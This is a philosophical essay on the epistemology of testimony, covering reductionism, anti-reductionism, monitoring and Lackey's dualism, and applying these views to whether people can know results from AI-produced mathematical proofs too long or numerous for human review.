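# Testimonial knowledge from machines, and the need to assess whether a source is reliable

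## What does it mean to know something because you were told, and what is in dispute about machines?

In philosophy, testimony means telling someone that something is so, in speech or in writing. A friend who reports last night's score testifies, and so does a textbook author. People learned much of what they know about history, science, politics and one another from testimony. The epistemology of testimony, a branch of the theory of knowledge, studies when such beliefs amount to knowledge and what the hearer must contribute. David Hume and Thomas Reid gave opposing answers in the eighteenth century. The subject has become pressing again because computer programs now produce statements in ordinary language, including answers to problems that no person has solved.

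The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a traveller who arrives in a new country and asks a stranger the way to her hotel. The stranger tells her that it is three blocks down the road. She seems to have every right to believe this, although she knows next to nothing about the stranger and very little about how honestly people in that town answer tourists. She also risks little, because she will find out in a few minutes if the stranger was wrong.

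A harder case arose on 26 October 2026, when the AI company OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework underlying much of modern physics, "exists", meaning that it has a firm mathematical foundation. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), OpenAI withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it, and the committee wanted to be convinced that it was correct before releasing it. Suppose the committee gave the whole proof to a capable mathematician. She could read the claim in a minute, but working through the argument might take her years, and no simple check would settle the matter sooner. If she believes the claim because the model produced it, does she know that it is true?

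### Knowledge, reliability and defeaters

Philosophers often start by defining knowledge as justified true belief, where "justified" is meant to exclude lucky guesses. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), summarising a paper by Billy Wheeler on robots as sources of knowledge, explains that a belief that is true by chance lacks the justification that knowledge requires.

Testimony shows why the definition is only a first approximation. In an example from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wilma has long known Fred to be a highly reliable speaker. Fred tells her that Barney has been at a conference all day. In one version Fred knows this, while in another he makes it up, for once, and Barney happens to have been at the conference anyway. Wilma's belief is true in both versions and she has the same grounds for trusting Fred,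 yet she seems to know where Barney was only in the version where Fred knew. A hearer can therefore do everything right and still fail to know because of a fault on the speaker's side.

A source's reliability is its tendency to say true things on a given kind of question. The kind of question matters because most people are more reliable about their own taste in music than about politics. In a person, reliability depends on competence, which is being in a position to get the matter right, and on sincerity, which is saying what one believes. An article in Communications of the ACM that applies research on testimony to chatbots mentions that a speaker can fail in either way, by being mistaken or by misleading on purpose.

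C. A. J. Coady counts a statement as testimony only if the speaker has the relevant competence, authority or credentials, whereas Elizabeth Fricker places no restriction on the subject matter or on the speaker's relation to it. Fricker's broader usage suits the present problem better because it includes unreliable testifiers, and so allows for the hearer's difficulty in spotting them.

A defeater is a reason to doubt a statement or its source that removes the justification for believing it. The general idea, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*, is that a belief can lose its good standing, or never gain it. If a police officer tells the traveller that her hotel is across the river, she has a defeater for the statement. If she notices that the stranger is drunk, she has one for the source. Many philosophers also recognise defeaters of which the hearer has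 no inkling. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* gives the case of a hearer who happens to meet the one reliable speaker in a sea of unreliable ones; her belief is true and well meant, but luck did too much of the work. (Some philosophers do not share that verdict.)

Unnoticed defeaters could easily arise with machines. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them the work of an unreleased model, and Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reported within days that several had been retracted or amended. A reader who picked a correct paper from the release may have been lucky. How lucky depends on the share of bad papers in the release, which can't be determined from a few early retractions.

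### Checking the source and checking the content

A hearer may be unable to tell whether a speaker is reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from David Barnett's work. Rebecca tells you that traffic is bad on one road, and Umar tells you that another road is clear. Rebecca is reliable and Umar is not, but you have no reason to trust one more than the other, so it would be odd if you were justified in believing Rebecca but not Umar. Cases like this make it tempting to hold that a hearer gains knowledge from testimony only if she can assess the testifier's reliability, which may be called the assessment requirement.

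Assessing a source differs from checking the content of a claim. The traveller can consider whether the stranger seems to be local and sober, or she can walk three blocks and look. If she had to look before she could believe the stranger, his or her word would be only a hint about where to go, and the traveller's knowledge would come from her own eyes. Requiring hearers to check the content would in effect deny that people learn anything from testimony as such. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that Plato and Locke thought testimony an inferior source of belief, roughly because the hearer does not verify the report but depends on the reliability and sincerity of others, often strangers. The assessment requirement is more modest, since it concerns only the source.

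*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026), a paper about how AI systems ought to treat the claims people put to them, draws a similar distinction. When someone can inspect an argument directly, knowing who made it adds nothing that inspection could not provide, but otherwise a claim's credibility depends partly on who makes it and why. The paper counts mathematical proofs among the arguments that can be inspected directly, which is plainly right for a half-page proof but not for a reader facing 1,147 pages.

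Most people rely on testimony even for short proofs. David Owens describes someone who believes a theorem because another person has proved it and told her so, without going through the reasoning herself. Similarly, Alvin Plantinga says he can learn from others that first-order logic is complete (a basic theorem about formal reasoning), though it is better still to see it for himself. That improvement does not imply that testimony gave him nothing.

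Checking what a source says can still provide evidence about the source. Someone whose friend often announces new pets can go and see them, and after a few visits she has a track record by which to judge the friend. James Van Cleve, defending a demanding view of testimony, says that he has confirmed thousands of reports, from the existence of the Grand Canyon to beer in the fridge. He argues that what matters is the proportion of his checks that came out well, not the proportion of his beliefs that he has checked. If he is right, a hearer can assess a source for claims she will never check, provided they are enough like the ones she has checked. That condition may be hard to meet with machines. But even if nobody can check a particular proof, people may still be able to assess the system that produced it.

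### How much the hearer herself must do

"Can assess" does not specify how much the hearer must do. On the strongest reading, she must already have what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "positive reasons for thinking that the speaker's testimony is reliable". The encyclopedia's strict version adds that these reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. Philosophers who accept this version are called reductionists. Non-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe what someone tells her unless she has a defeater.

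On a milder reading, the hearer only needs to be able to get the reasons. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Audi holds that people form beliefs from testimony directly, without inference, but that their other beliefs supply the justification and could serve as support if needed. The traveller does not reason about strangers, but if a companion asked why she believed this one, she might answer that people seldom lie about where a hotel is and that the man did not hesitate. Audi has in mind reasons that the hearer already has but hasn't used. One can extend the idea to reasons she would have to find, say by asking in a shop.

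Alternatively, the reasons for thinking a source reliable may lie with other people. Goldberg developed a view of this sort for young children, who cannot do much to weigh evidence against what adults tell them. Reliable caretakers shield them from bad testimony, and Goldberg concludes that other people's thinking is part of what makes the child's belief knowledge. He regards this lesson as radical. Applying it to adults is a natural further step, but the cases differ, because a parent screens what reaches the child, whereas a layperson who trusts a laboratory seldom has anyone screening testimony for her in particular. On this reading, a hearer satisfies the assessment requirement if someone in her community has good reasons to think the source reliable.

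The communal reading demands the least of the individual, but it is not weaker in every respect. It requires that somebody has actually assessed the source, so it is not satisfied merely because a hearer could get reasons that nobody has collected yet. The choice of reading would matter a great deal in practice for the Yang–Mills proof. Hardly anyone could know the result from the model's testimony if each believer must have her own reasons for trusting the model, but everyone might if it is enough that a few specialists have such reasons.

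### Outputs that exceed review capacity

Review capacity is how much people can check with the time and skill they have. Outputs can exceed it by number alone. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts claiming full or partial solutions to 372 open problems, and the computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue in *The Industrialization of Noise* that so many manuscripts overwhelm a finite supply of human attention. Their writing is polemical (they call the release industrial pollution), but this point doesn't depend on the rhetoric. A specialist could perhaps referee any one of the manuscripts, but no specialist could referee them all.

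A single output can also be too long for a person to follow, even if every step in it is easy. When Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in November 2026, he published about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a small program can test each step of a proof mechanically. The Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes the code as too much for any human to digest. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) says a version in ordinary mathematical prose would run to some 60,000 pages; Alpöge had first given a figure of over 250,000, which he later called a joke. *Grounds for trust* (2019) likewise observes that computer simulations exceed human abilities because they involve so many steps. Philosophers call a process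 opaque to a person when she does not or cannot know the steps that matter.

An output may also be short but too hard to follow, though the evidence for this is thinner. The writer in Information Age tells of a senior colleague who tried to read the OpenAI paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Bad exposition could cause that reaction as easily as deep mathematics, and a baffled reader often cannot tell which is the cause. Extra readers help when there are too many papers, or when a very long one can be divided among them, but not when none of them can follow the argument.

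This problem predates AI systems that write proofs. The Indian Express article *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the most efficient way to pack spheres, which combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with extensive computer calculations. After years of review, the referees at *Annals of Mathematics* could not certify the whole proof. Although Hales was a human author whose reputation his colleagues could assess, they still could not vouch for the proof's content.

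### The argument

With these terms in place, the dispute about machines comes down to a short argument:

1. A hearer gains knowledge on a testifier's word only if she can assess the testifier's reliability.
2. Nobody can assess the reliability of outputs that lie beyond human review.
3. So nobody gains knowledge from such outputs on the machine's word.

The argument also assumes, without saying so, that a machine is a testifier. And "can assess" must mean the same thing throughout. If premise 1 allows anyone in a community to do the assessing, then premise 2 must be true of the whole community, including experts, and not just of ordinary users.

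The conclusion does not apply to the many machine answers that people can check, and it does not rule out learning the same truths in another way. The day after Alpöge's announcement, the non-profit organisation that develops Lean said that it had run his code through the language's checker and had full confidence in the proof. Someone who believes the Riemann Hypothesis because of that statement relies on the organisation and its checker, not on the word of Claude, the Anthropic model that Alpöge used to find the proof.

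One could reply by denying premise 1. Non-reductionists will say that a hearer doesn't need to assess a source's reliability if she has no defeater. Some reliabilists, who hold that a belief is justified when a reliable process produces it, will say that a testifier's actual reliability is enough, whether or not anyone can assess it.

Others will deny premise 2 and look for ways to assess a machine without reading everything it produces. They could look at its record on questions that people can check, test the process behind its answers, or use a proof checker. *Grounds for trust* takes this approach, since it aims to justify relying on computational methods whose steps no one fully knows.

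One can also deny that this is a case of testimony. Definitions of testimony usually require the speaker to have communicative intentions, and *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* observes that present AI systems probably lack them. A belief formed from a model's output would then be instrument-based, like a belief about the time formed by looking at a watch, and Premise 1, which concerns testifiers, would not apply. Wheeler poses the same choice between testimony and instrument for robots.

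Finally, one can accept the conclusion. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) comes close to doing so. It uses the term "epistemia" for a condition in which fluent wording replaces evaluation, so that a user feels she has an answer without having exercised judgement, while the system that produced it cannot form or revise beliefs. In the older debate, critics of demanding views object that these views imply small children don't know what their parents tell them. Van Cleve accepts this implication and says a child's early trust has a practical justification, not an epistemic one. A mathematician could likewise accept that she doesn't know a theorem whose proof nobody can read, and continue to use it.

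## Must a hearer have reasons to think the speaker reliable?

The first premise of that argument, the assessment requirement, is much older than the worry about machines. Hume held that a hearer is entitled to believe a report only because experience has taught her that such reports tend to be true. Reid held that people naturally trust one another, and are right to do so before they have any such experience. In 1973, Coady introduced the terms "reductionism" for Hume's approach and "anti-reductionism" for Reid's. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers now accept Hume's view in full or nearly full form, though some still require more of hearers than Reid did.

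### Hume's appeal to experience

In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume argues that we learn to trust testimony from experience, just as we learn to expect rain when dark clouds gather. He says our confidence in witnesses comes only from observing people's usual truthfulness and "the usual conformity of facts to the reports of witnesses". When some of our experience supports a report and some counts against it, he thinks we should subtract the weaker evidence from the stronger and believe only as firmly as the remainder allows.

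Suppose a neighbour says that the bridge is closed. On Hume's picture, the hearer can reason that this neighbour, or people like her, have generally been right about such things, so the neighbour is probably right now, and the bridge is closed. The hearer relies on perception for what the neighbour said, on memory for the past record, and on inference for the conclusion. This view is called "reductionism" because it reduces the justification for believing testimony to justification from these other sources. The hearer need not rehearse the argument every time, but she must have enough cases in her own experience where reports matched the facts.

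Global reductionism holds that a hearer needs positive reasons to think testimony in general is reliable. Coady argued that nobody has a large enough record of past testimony to supply those reasons. He also charged the view with circularity, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a chain of informants. A hearer confirms what Alice said by asking Bill. To learn whether Bill is reliable, she asks Carly. To learn whether Carly is reliable, she must either return to Alice or Bill, which is circular, or ask Donald, about whom the same question arises.

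Coady also objected that people check too little at first hand. A person would have to confirm many facts herself in each of history, medicine and biology to find out whether testimony about those fields is reliable, and hardly anyone has the time or the means. The two objections support each other, because much of what passes for checking is comparing one report with another, as when a student looks up a date in a second encyclopedia. If those comparisons don't count, people have few checks left.

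Van Cleve's point that the success rate of one's checks matters more than their number is a partial answer. A small sample can be enough if it is representative, but one person's checks are mostly of everyday matters, such as what is in the fridge. They give her little evidence about whether reports on the Punic Wars or blood chemistry are reliable.

This leads to a further difficulty, which the Stanford entry credits to Elizabeth Fricker. Reliability varies so much with the subject that an average over all testimony is of little use for deciding whether to believe a particular remark. A hearer who somehow established that most assertions are true would still have to ask whether this one was of a kind that is usually true.

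### Fricker's local reductionism

Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, agrees that the attempt to vindicate testimony as a whole is hopeless, but she denies that anyone needs to make it. Her opponents believe in a presumptive right to trust: on any occasion a hearer may assume, without evidence, that what the speaker says is true, unless special circumstances defeat the assumption. She reconstructs one of their main arguments like this:

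1. People often gain knowledge from testimony.
2. In general, a hearer cannot get independent confirmation that a given speaker is trustworthy.
3. So people gain knowledge from testimony only if hearers have a presumptive right to trust.
4. So hearers have that right.

Fricker calls the second step the Negative Claim. She finds both this claim and the presumptive right in the Nyaya school of Indian philosophy, and thinks that Coady's early work implies the same argument. She accepts the first step but attacks the second. Coady's objections may show that a hearer can't confirm that all testimony is reliable at once, but they don't show that a hearer can never confirm that one speaker is trustworthy on one occasion. Fricker's local reductionism requires only this second kind of confirmation.

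Fricker requires evidence that is independent only of the word of the speaker in question, so the hearer may draw on what other people have told her. Fricker sees no point in the strict reductionist's ban on reasons that ultimately rest on any testimony. Adults owe their language and much of their picture of the world to what others told them in childhood, and Fricker does not think they should try to justify their beliefs without relying on any of it.

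On Fricker's account, the hearer needs evidence that the speaker is trustworthy, which she defines for a single utterance. The speaker must be sincere in making it and competent on the point, meaning that if she sincerely asserted it on this occasion, it would be true. If a hearer knows that the speaker is both sincere and competent, and knows what she asserted, it follows that the assertion is true.

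Fricker wants the hearer to assess a property of the speaker herself, so that evidence about the source stays separate from evidence about the content. For this, it is not enough to know that *if* the speaker says it is raining, then it is raining. In elementary logic, such a conditional is true whenever its second half is true, so a hearer who can see the rain through the window already knows it, even if the speaker is a compulsive liar whom she has no reason to trust. To keep the two kinds of evidence separate, Fricker also thinks a hearer should not mark a witness down merely because the witness reports something incredible. The hearer should first estimate how trustworthy the witness is, and then weigh that estimate against the other evidence.

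Because the definition concerns a single utterance, the speaker's general reputation is relevant but not decisive. A notoriously inaccurate person can still be right about what he had for breakfast, and a hearer may be able to tell that a habitual liar means what he says this time. A usually reliable friend may be unreliable about a quarrel she is emotionally involved in.

Fricker allows that a hearer can judge a speaker by her track record, but thinks it better to work out why the speaker said what she did, in the ordinary way that people understand one another. If the best explanation is that the speaker believed what she said and was in a position to know it, the hearer has grounds for trust. Fricker illustrates the weakness of relying on track records alone with Bertrand Russell's chicken, which expects its feeder to bring food as usual on the day she comes to kill it. Fricker remarks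 that the chicken would have done better to interpret its feeder.

Fricker reduces the demand on hearers to assess speakers by allowing what she calls default positions. A hearer may take a speaker to be sincere unless she notices signs of deceit. She may also take the speaker to be competent on matters that people nearly always get right, such as familiar objects in plain view, very recent events in their own lives, or where they work. In both cases she must stay alert for signs to the contrary, which Fricker thinks people mostly do without noticing. On other subjects the hearer may not assume competence by default, and needs specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities and circumstances. Fricker adds that people rightly look harder at a speaker's credentials when a mistake would be serious.

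Fricker argues that a presumptive right excuses the hearer from assessing the speaker, whereas a default guides that assessment. Sceptics may still feel that the two are the same. Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson have argued that an anti-reductionist can also require hearers to be sensitive to warning signs. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, much of this dispute may be about how to label the positions.

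Fricker and her opponents disagree more deeply about why the defaults hold. She thinks they hold because people who seem sincere usually are, and because normal people are seldom wrong about everyday things. She allows that there could be a community where neither was true. People there might still talk to one another well enough, since language has uses other than passing on information, but they would gain much less knowledge by listening.

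Young children are the hardest case for Fricker's theory. At some stage a child seems to believe what adults say without any idea that they might be wrong, so she cannot assess whether they are sincere or competent. If knowledge from testimony requires such an assessment, the child gains no knowledge from what her parents tell her. In a footnote Fricker wonders whether she is being unkind to children, and reports from casual talks with developmental psychologists that they learn to lie remarkably early, which suggests that they soon understand that what people say can be false. That may lower the age at which the problem disappears, but the problem remains for younger children. Fricker also suggests that anyone who still finds her theory too demanding may really be objecting to the idea that knowledge requires justification.

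In a 1995 paper, she required positive reasons only of mature hearers. Children who are still developing may believe what they are told if they have no reason not to. This gives the intuitively right result, but it creates two standards for testimony, and it is not obvious when a growing child passes from one to the other.

### Reid on the trust of children

Reid argues that if trust came from reasoning and experience, it would grow with them and be weakest in infants. In fact it is strongest in childhood, and experience then limits it. He concludes that trust is "the gift of Nature", which lets other people's reason guide us before our own is ready. *Refining Reid's principle of credulity* develops this idea into a theory in which people accept what others assert as a general rule, but learn exceptions over time. Since people learn different exceptions, we can reasonably expect two adults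 to react differently to the same story.

On Reid's view, then, a hearer needs only to understand what the speaker said and to have no defeater.

The argument about children, though, concerns where trust comes from, and a natural tendency can be a bad one, as a child's taste for sugar can be. To show that trust is justified as well as natural, Reid and his followers compare it with perception. People rely on their eyes without first proving that eyes are reliable. If that is reasonable, they argue, it should be equally reasonable to rely on the natural capacity for learning from others, which works alongside people's natural tendency to tell the truth.

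Paul Faulkner argues that testimony differs from perception because a speaker can decide to deceive, while a tree cannot. Christopher Green replies that deceivers also plant fake objects, yet nobody thinks we must rule out fakes before believing our eyes. Peter Graham adds that if human freedom made speakers unpredictable, the reductionist would be no better off, because no amount of evidence about a speaker's past would show what he will do next.

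These replies seem good enough to show that the possibility of deception does not by itself set testimony apart from perception. However, people meet lies more often than they meet fake trees, and how often a source misleads is surely relevant to whether one may trust it by default. Reid himself did not treat testimony and perception as fully alike. He noted that we rely on someone's authority when we believe testimony, but not when we believe our senses.

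### Burge on intelligible speech

Tyler Burge tried to give Reid's position a foundation that does not depend on how people happen to behave. In "Content Preservation" (1993) he defends the Acceptance Principle, under which a person is entitled to accept as true what someone presents to her as true if she understands it and has no stronger reasons not to. An entitlement in Burge's sense is a right to believe something, and a person can have this right without being able to explain it.

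Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, gives an example of the kind of exchange Burge has in mind. You ask a stranger where she grew up, and she says Spokane. You have never heard of it, so you ask where it is. She says it is in Washington State and its weather is nothing like Seattle's. You have no special grounds for thinking her trustworthy or untrustworthy. According to the Acceptance Principle, you may still believe her.

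Burge's reason for this is based on the fact that the speaker makes sense. On Graham's reading, the argument has two steps. First, an intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source, because to express a thought rather than just make a noise, a being must have beliefs and intentions, deal with the world through them, and respond to reasons. Second, a rational source is a sign of truth, because a rational being has capacities such as perception, memory and inference, which in normal conditions give it mostly true beliefs and help it correct false ones. An intelligible statement is therefore a sign of truth, though other evidence can override it. The hearer never appeals to a record of past reports. Graham points out that the reasoning applies equally to a human, a Martian or "an intelligent blob", so long as the source is rational.

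Burge also compares hearing someone speak with remembering. A person on the last page of a long deduction relies on her memory only to keep the earlier results available, and "my memory is usually accurate" is not a step in her proof. Malmgren, in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, quotes Burge's claim that such a process "adds no force to a justification or entitlement". Burge thinks that perceiving someone's words can work in the same way, carrying a thought from one mind to another without adding a premise about how reliable speakers are.

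The obvious problem is lying. A rational person may have an interest in saying something false, so it is unclear why her rationality should be a sign that she is telling the truth. Graham admits that this step from rationality to truthfulness left him "adrift" for a long time. Burge answers that one function of reason is to present the truth, regardless of anyone's special interests. A liar may act rationally given what she wants, but she sets her practical reasoning against this function, and so is not fully rational in a broader sense. If a hearer has no hint that special interests are involved, she may presume that the speaker's reason is working as a whole.

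Graham accepts the Acceptance Principle for the sake of argument, but doubts that it follows from the nature of reason. Something can have a function and usually fail to perform it. The function of sperm is to fertilise eggs, but very few do. A rabbit's danger detector can keep the rabbit alive even if most of its alarms are false. So even if reason has the function of presenting truth to others, it doesn't follow that rational beings usually tell the truth.

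Graham also points out that Burge's later view of perception creates a problem for his account of testimony. In the 1990s Burge thought that perception was necessarily reliable in normal conditions, but by 2003 he had given this up. People learn much of what they tell one another by perception, so if perception need not be reliable, it is hard to see how testimony that depends on it must be. Finally, Graham suspects that Burge moves too quickly between an impersonal function of reason, which is to serve truth whatever anyone's interests, and a transpersonal one, which is to pass truth on to other people.

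If Graham is right, the Acceptance Principle could still be true, but because of contingent facts about human social life. Burge would then be much closer to Fricker, who bases her defaults on such facts, and he could no longer extend the principle to Martians without first learning something about them.

A hearer can be entitled to believe a report that is false, and so not gain knowledge from it. For her to be entitled, Burge requires that her capacity to understand and accept what people say work properly and be reliable in normal conditions. Graham explains normal conditions as roughly those in which the capacity developed, both in human evolution and in the hearer's own childhood. If she is now surrounded by habitual liars but doesn't realise it, she keeps her entitlement and can't be blamed as unreasonable for believing them, although most of what she now believes may be false.

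### The stranger and the blogger

Reid and Burge can easily explain why the traveller who asks a stranger the way to her hotel may believe him, because she understood him and saw nothing suspicious. Critics of local reductionism think the case is hard for Fricker, since the traveller has so little evidence about the man. Fricker's default in favour of sincerity helps, but her examples of everyday matters on which anyone is presumed competent don't include the location of a hotel. Perhaps it is close enough to them if the man lives nearby. Tim Kenyon defends local reductionism by pointing out that hearers can draw on the context even when they know little about the speaker. The traveller might notice, for instance, that the man is carrying groceries and has nothing to gain by misleading her. Whether the case counts against Fricker depends on whether such slight and general evidence can be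 a good reason to believe him. I see nothing in the example to suggest that it can't be for such an ordinary question.

Fricker uses the case of an anonymous blogger against anti-reductionism. Someone reads a post on an arbitrary website and knows nothing about its author. If she had a simple presumptive right to believe what she is told, she could believe the post, which seems careless. An anti-reductionist can reply that an adult who has used the internet has a reason for doubt, because she knows how often anonymous posts are wrong. That reply is plausible for a post about vaccines or share prices. It is less plausible for a post about what the blogger ate that morning, but believing such a post also seems less careless. Both sides can therefore reach sensible verdicts about the blogger by appealing to what experienced readers know. A case that distinguishes the two views would need a source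 about which the hearer has learned nothing from experience.

### The alien diary

Jennifer Lackey devised such a case. Sam, an ordinary adult, is walking in a forest when he sees someone drop a book. He can tell from her appearance that she is an alien, but he knows nothing about her kind or her planet. The book seems to be a diary in English, and after reading the first page Sam believes that tigers ate some of the aliens who came to explore Earth. Lackey stipulates that the diary really is in English and that its author is reliable and right about the tigers. Sam has no evidence against any of this.

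Lackey still thinks he would be irrational to believe it. For all he knows, deceiving others is normal among the aliens. Their language might look exactly like English but use "not" to affirm things. What looks like a diary might be their science fiction. If she is right, a hearer can have no evidence against a report and still not be justified in believing it.

Some philosophers disagree about Sam, and think he may believe the diary until he has reason to doubt it. Green offers a parallel from perception. Suppose you are suddenly in an unfamiliar place, looking at what seems to be a window with objects behind it. It could be a screen showing a magnified picture of something far away, and you have no evidence that it isn't. Green argues that if you may still believe what you see, it is unclear why Sam should need evidence about the alien. Someone who shares Lackey's view could answer that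 in such a strange place, you shouldn't believe what you see either.

Perrine's *In Defense of Non-Reductionism in the Epistemology of Testimony* agrees with Lackey that Sam does not know about the tigers, but denies that this refutes anti-reductionism. Sam is an adult who knows many ways in which testimony can go wrong. Experience lets him dismiss most of them as wildly improbable when the speaker is human. He knows that he has no experience with aliens, so he ought to be in doubt about the diary. That doubt is a defeater, and anti-reductionists have always said that defeaters take knowledge away.

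Perrine tests this explanation by changing the case. If Sam doesn't see who dropped the book, and the first page doesn't suggest an alien author, he reasonably takes it for a human diary, and Perrine thinks he can gain knowledge from it. If Sam is four years old and believes that an alien dropped the book, Perrine thinks he can still know about the tigers, because he hasn't yet learned how testimony can fail and so has no doubts. The child can therefore know something from the page that the adult can't, because the adult knows more. Perrine accepts this consequence and says that standards for other sources of knowledge also rise as people learn about them.

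Perrine denies that this gives Lackey what she wanted, since Sam's lack of evidence for the diary is not enough to defeat his belief without his background knowledge of how testimony fails. The two positions therefore still differ in theory, as the four-year-old illustrates. But the two philosophers have much the same practical advice for an adult who realises that a source is radically new, which is that he needs some positive evidence before he believes it.

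### Lackey's dualism

Lackey places conditions on both the speaker and the hearer rather than siding with Fricker. Philosophy Now's *Learning from Words*, a review of Lackey's 2008 book of the same name, reports her view that reductionists have looked only at the hearer and non-reductionists only at the speaker. Her alternative, summed up in the title of her earlier chapter, *It Takes Two to Tango*, is that the speaker must in fact be a reliable testifier and the hearer must have some reasons of her own, not drawn from testimony, for relying on the speaker.

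On this view, the hearer's reasons can be much weaker than those a standard reductionist demands. They need only be strong enough that relying on the speaker is not irrational, because the speaker's actual reliability supplies the rest of the justification. Palermos, in *Dualism in the Epistemology of Testimony and the Ability Intuition*, therefore describes testimonial justification as neither reducible to perception, memory and induction nor completely independent of them.

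This view handles the traveller well, because her slight general knowledge of how people give directions makes it not irrational to believe the stranger, and her belief is justified if he is reliable. The view also fits the example of Wilma and Fred, in which Wilma's grounds stay the same and only facts about Fred change. Sam's belief is not justified, however reliable the alien may be, because Sam has no reasons at all. Lackey cites psychological studies as evidence that even young children can appreciate positive reasons, which matters to her view because a child without such reasons would be in Sam's position.

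David Barnett's example of the two traffic reports shows a drawback of the division of labour. A driver has the same modest reasons for trusting both speakers and can't tell the difference between them, but she meets Lackey's conditions only for the report of Rebecca, the reliable one. Lackey can reply that this is just what it means to depend on other people, but that won't satisfy those who think a hearer should be able to tell whether her belief is justified.

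It is also hard to say how much evidence makes reliance "not irrational". Most interesting cases lie between the traveller, who has enough evidence, and Sam, who has too little.

The table gives each account's verdict on whether the hearer may justifiably believe what she reads or hears.

| Account | What the hearer must have | Young child | Stranger | Anonymous blogger | Alien diary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
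| Hume, read as a global reductionist | A record of her own showing that testimony is generally reliable | No | Yes, given the record | Yes, given the record and no contrary evidence | No, if the record covers only humans |
| Fricker | Evidence that this speaker is sincere and competent on this point, helped by defaults | No in 1994, yes in 1995 | Probably | Not on specialised subjects | No |
| Reid | Understanding and no defeater | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless she has reason for doubt | Disputed; Perrine says no for an adult |
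| Burge | Understanding and no stronger reasons against | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless she has reason for doubt | Entitled at first, but doubt may defeat it |
| Lackey | Reasons that make reliance not irrational, with a speaker who is in fact reliable | Yes, with minimal reasons | Yes, if he is reliable | No, without some reason | No |

### Meeting an unfamiliar kind of source

Suppose a hearer receives fluent, confident statements from a kind of source that nobody has dealt with before. A follower of Hume would tell her to start with no trust and to check the statements against the facts wherever she can. She may trust the source more as its statements prove accurate, but only on statements like those she has checked.

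Fricker would not let the hearer use the ordinary defaults, because they rest on facts about people. The hearer would need specific knowledge of what the source is competent at, and some understanding of why it says what it does. She could get part of this from others who had studied the source, since Fricker rules out only the source's own word. She would also have to regard the source as an agent making assertions. Fricker does not count it as testimony when someone merely finds that a creature's noises correlate with certain states of the world and reads them like a barometer.

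Reid's followers would not require a hearer to have favourable evidence at the outset. But if Perrine is right, an adult who notices that the source is new has grounds for doubt, and will need evidence to answer that doubt. Burge would say she is entitled to accept the statements if their intelligibility is a sign of a rational source. He too allows that people often need empirical reasons to deal with reasonable doubts, and according to Perrine he concedes that his Acceptance Principle does not often apply.

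Lackey would let the hearer rely on the source sooner than Hume would. A few successful checks, or some knowledge of how the source works, might be enough to make reliance not irrational. Whether the hearer's beliefs were then justified would depend on the source's actual reliability, which the hearer might not yet be able to determine.

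## Is it enough to watch for warning signs, and can people do it?

Some philosophers take a position between requiring hearers to gather evidence about each speaker and letting them believe whatever they understand. They say a hearer may believe a speaker she knows nothing about as long as she monitors him, meaning that she stays alert and would notice if something were wrong. The traveller could meet this demand, since she would have noticed if the man had slurred his words or winked at a companion. But monitoring protects a hearer only if she can spot warning signs, and psychologists have found that people are surprisingly bad at telling when someone is lying.

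### The charge of gullibility

Fricker lets a hearer presume that a speaker is sincere, provided she stays alert to signs of untrustworthiness. Being alert means being disposed to notice such signs and respond to them if there were any, so the traveller can be monitoring the man even if he gives her nothing to notice. Fricker doesn't ask the hearer to list the cues she responded to, but does expect her to be able to say something in defence of her trust, even if only that the speaker "seemed perfectly normal". A hearer who doesn't assess the speaker in this way believes blindly, which Fricker calls gullibility.

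Herbert (2025), in *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge*, illustrates the charge with an example from Sanford Goldberg. Polyanna thinks so well of people that it never occurs to her that anyone might lie or be mistaken. Erika tells her something, and Polyanna believes it. Polyanna has no reason to doubt Erika, but she would have believed her just as readily if she had. Goldberg thinks any adequate theory must count Polyanna's belief as unjustified. The simplest kind of non-reductionism counts it as justified, because Polyanna understood Erika and has no defeater. Herbert places Burge's view in this group, since Burge says that only reasons available to the hearer can remove her entitlement, and does not require her to look for them.

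Goldberg and Henderson (2006), in *Monitoring and anti-reductionism in the epistemology of testimony*, reply that non-reductionists too can require hearers to be alert, without requiring positive reasons for trust. They compare testimony with memory, as Michaelian (2010) explains in *In defence of gullibility*. When a woman remembers leaving her car by the church, a process she is unaware of checks whether the memory is vivid and fits her other beliefs. If the memory fails this check, she doesn't believe it. Few people would conclude that she needs evidence that her memory is reliable before she may rely on it. Goldberg and Henderson think hearers check what people tell them in much the same way.

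Fricker had anticipated this move in 1994, arguing that a duty to watch constantly for signs of untrustworthiness is hardly different from a duty to assess the speaker. In *Varieties of anti-reductionism about testimony*, her 2006 reply to Goldberg and Henderson, she also explained that she meant "gullible" in roughly its everyday sense, for someone whose way of responding to what she hears fails to screen out falsehoods. Later, in *Unreliable Testimony*, she declined to argue about whether a theory with an unconscious filter should still be called "anti-reductionism", and insisted only that the hearer must have an effective filter.

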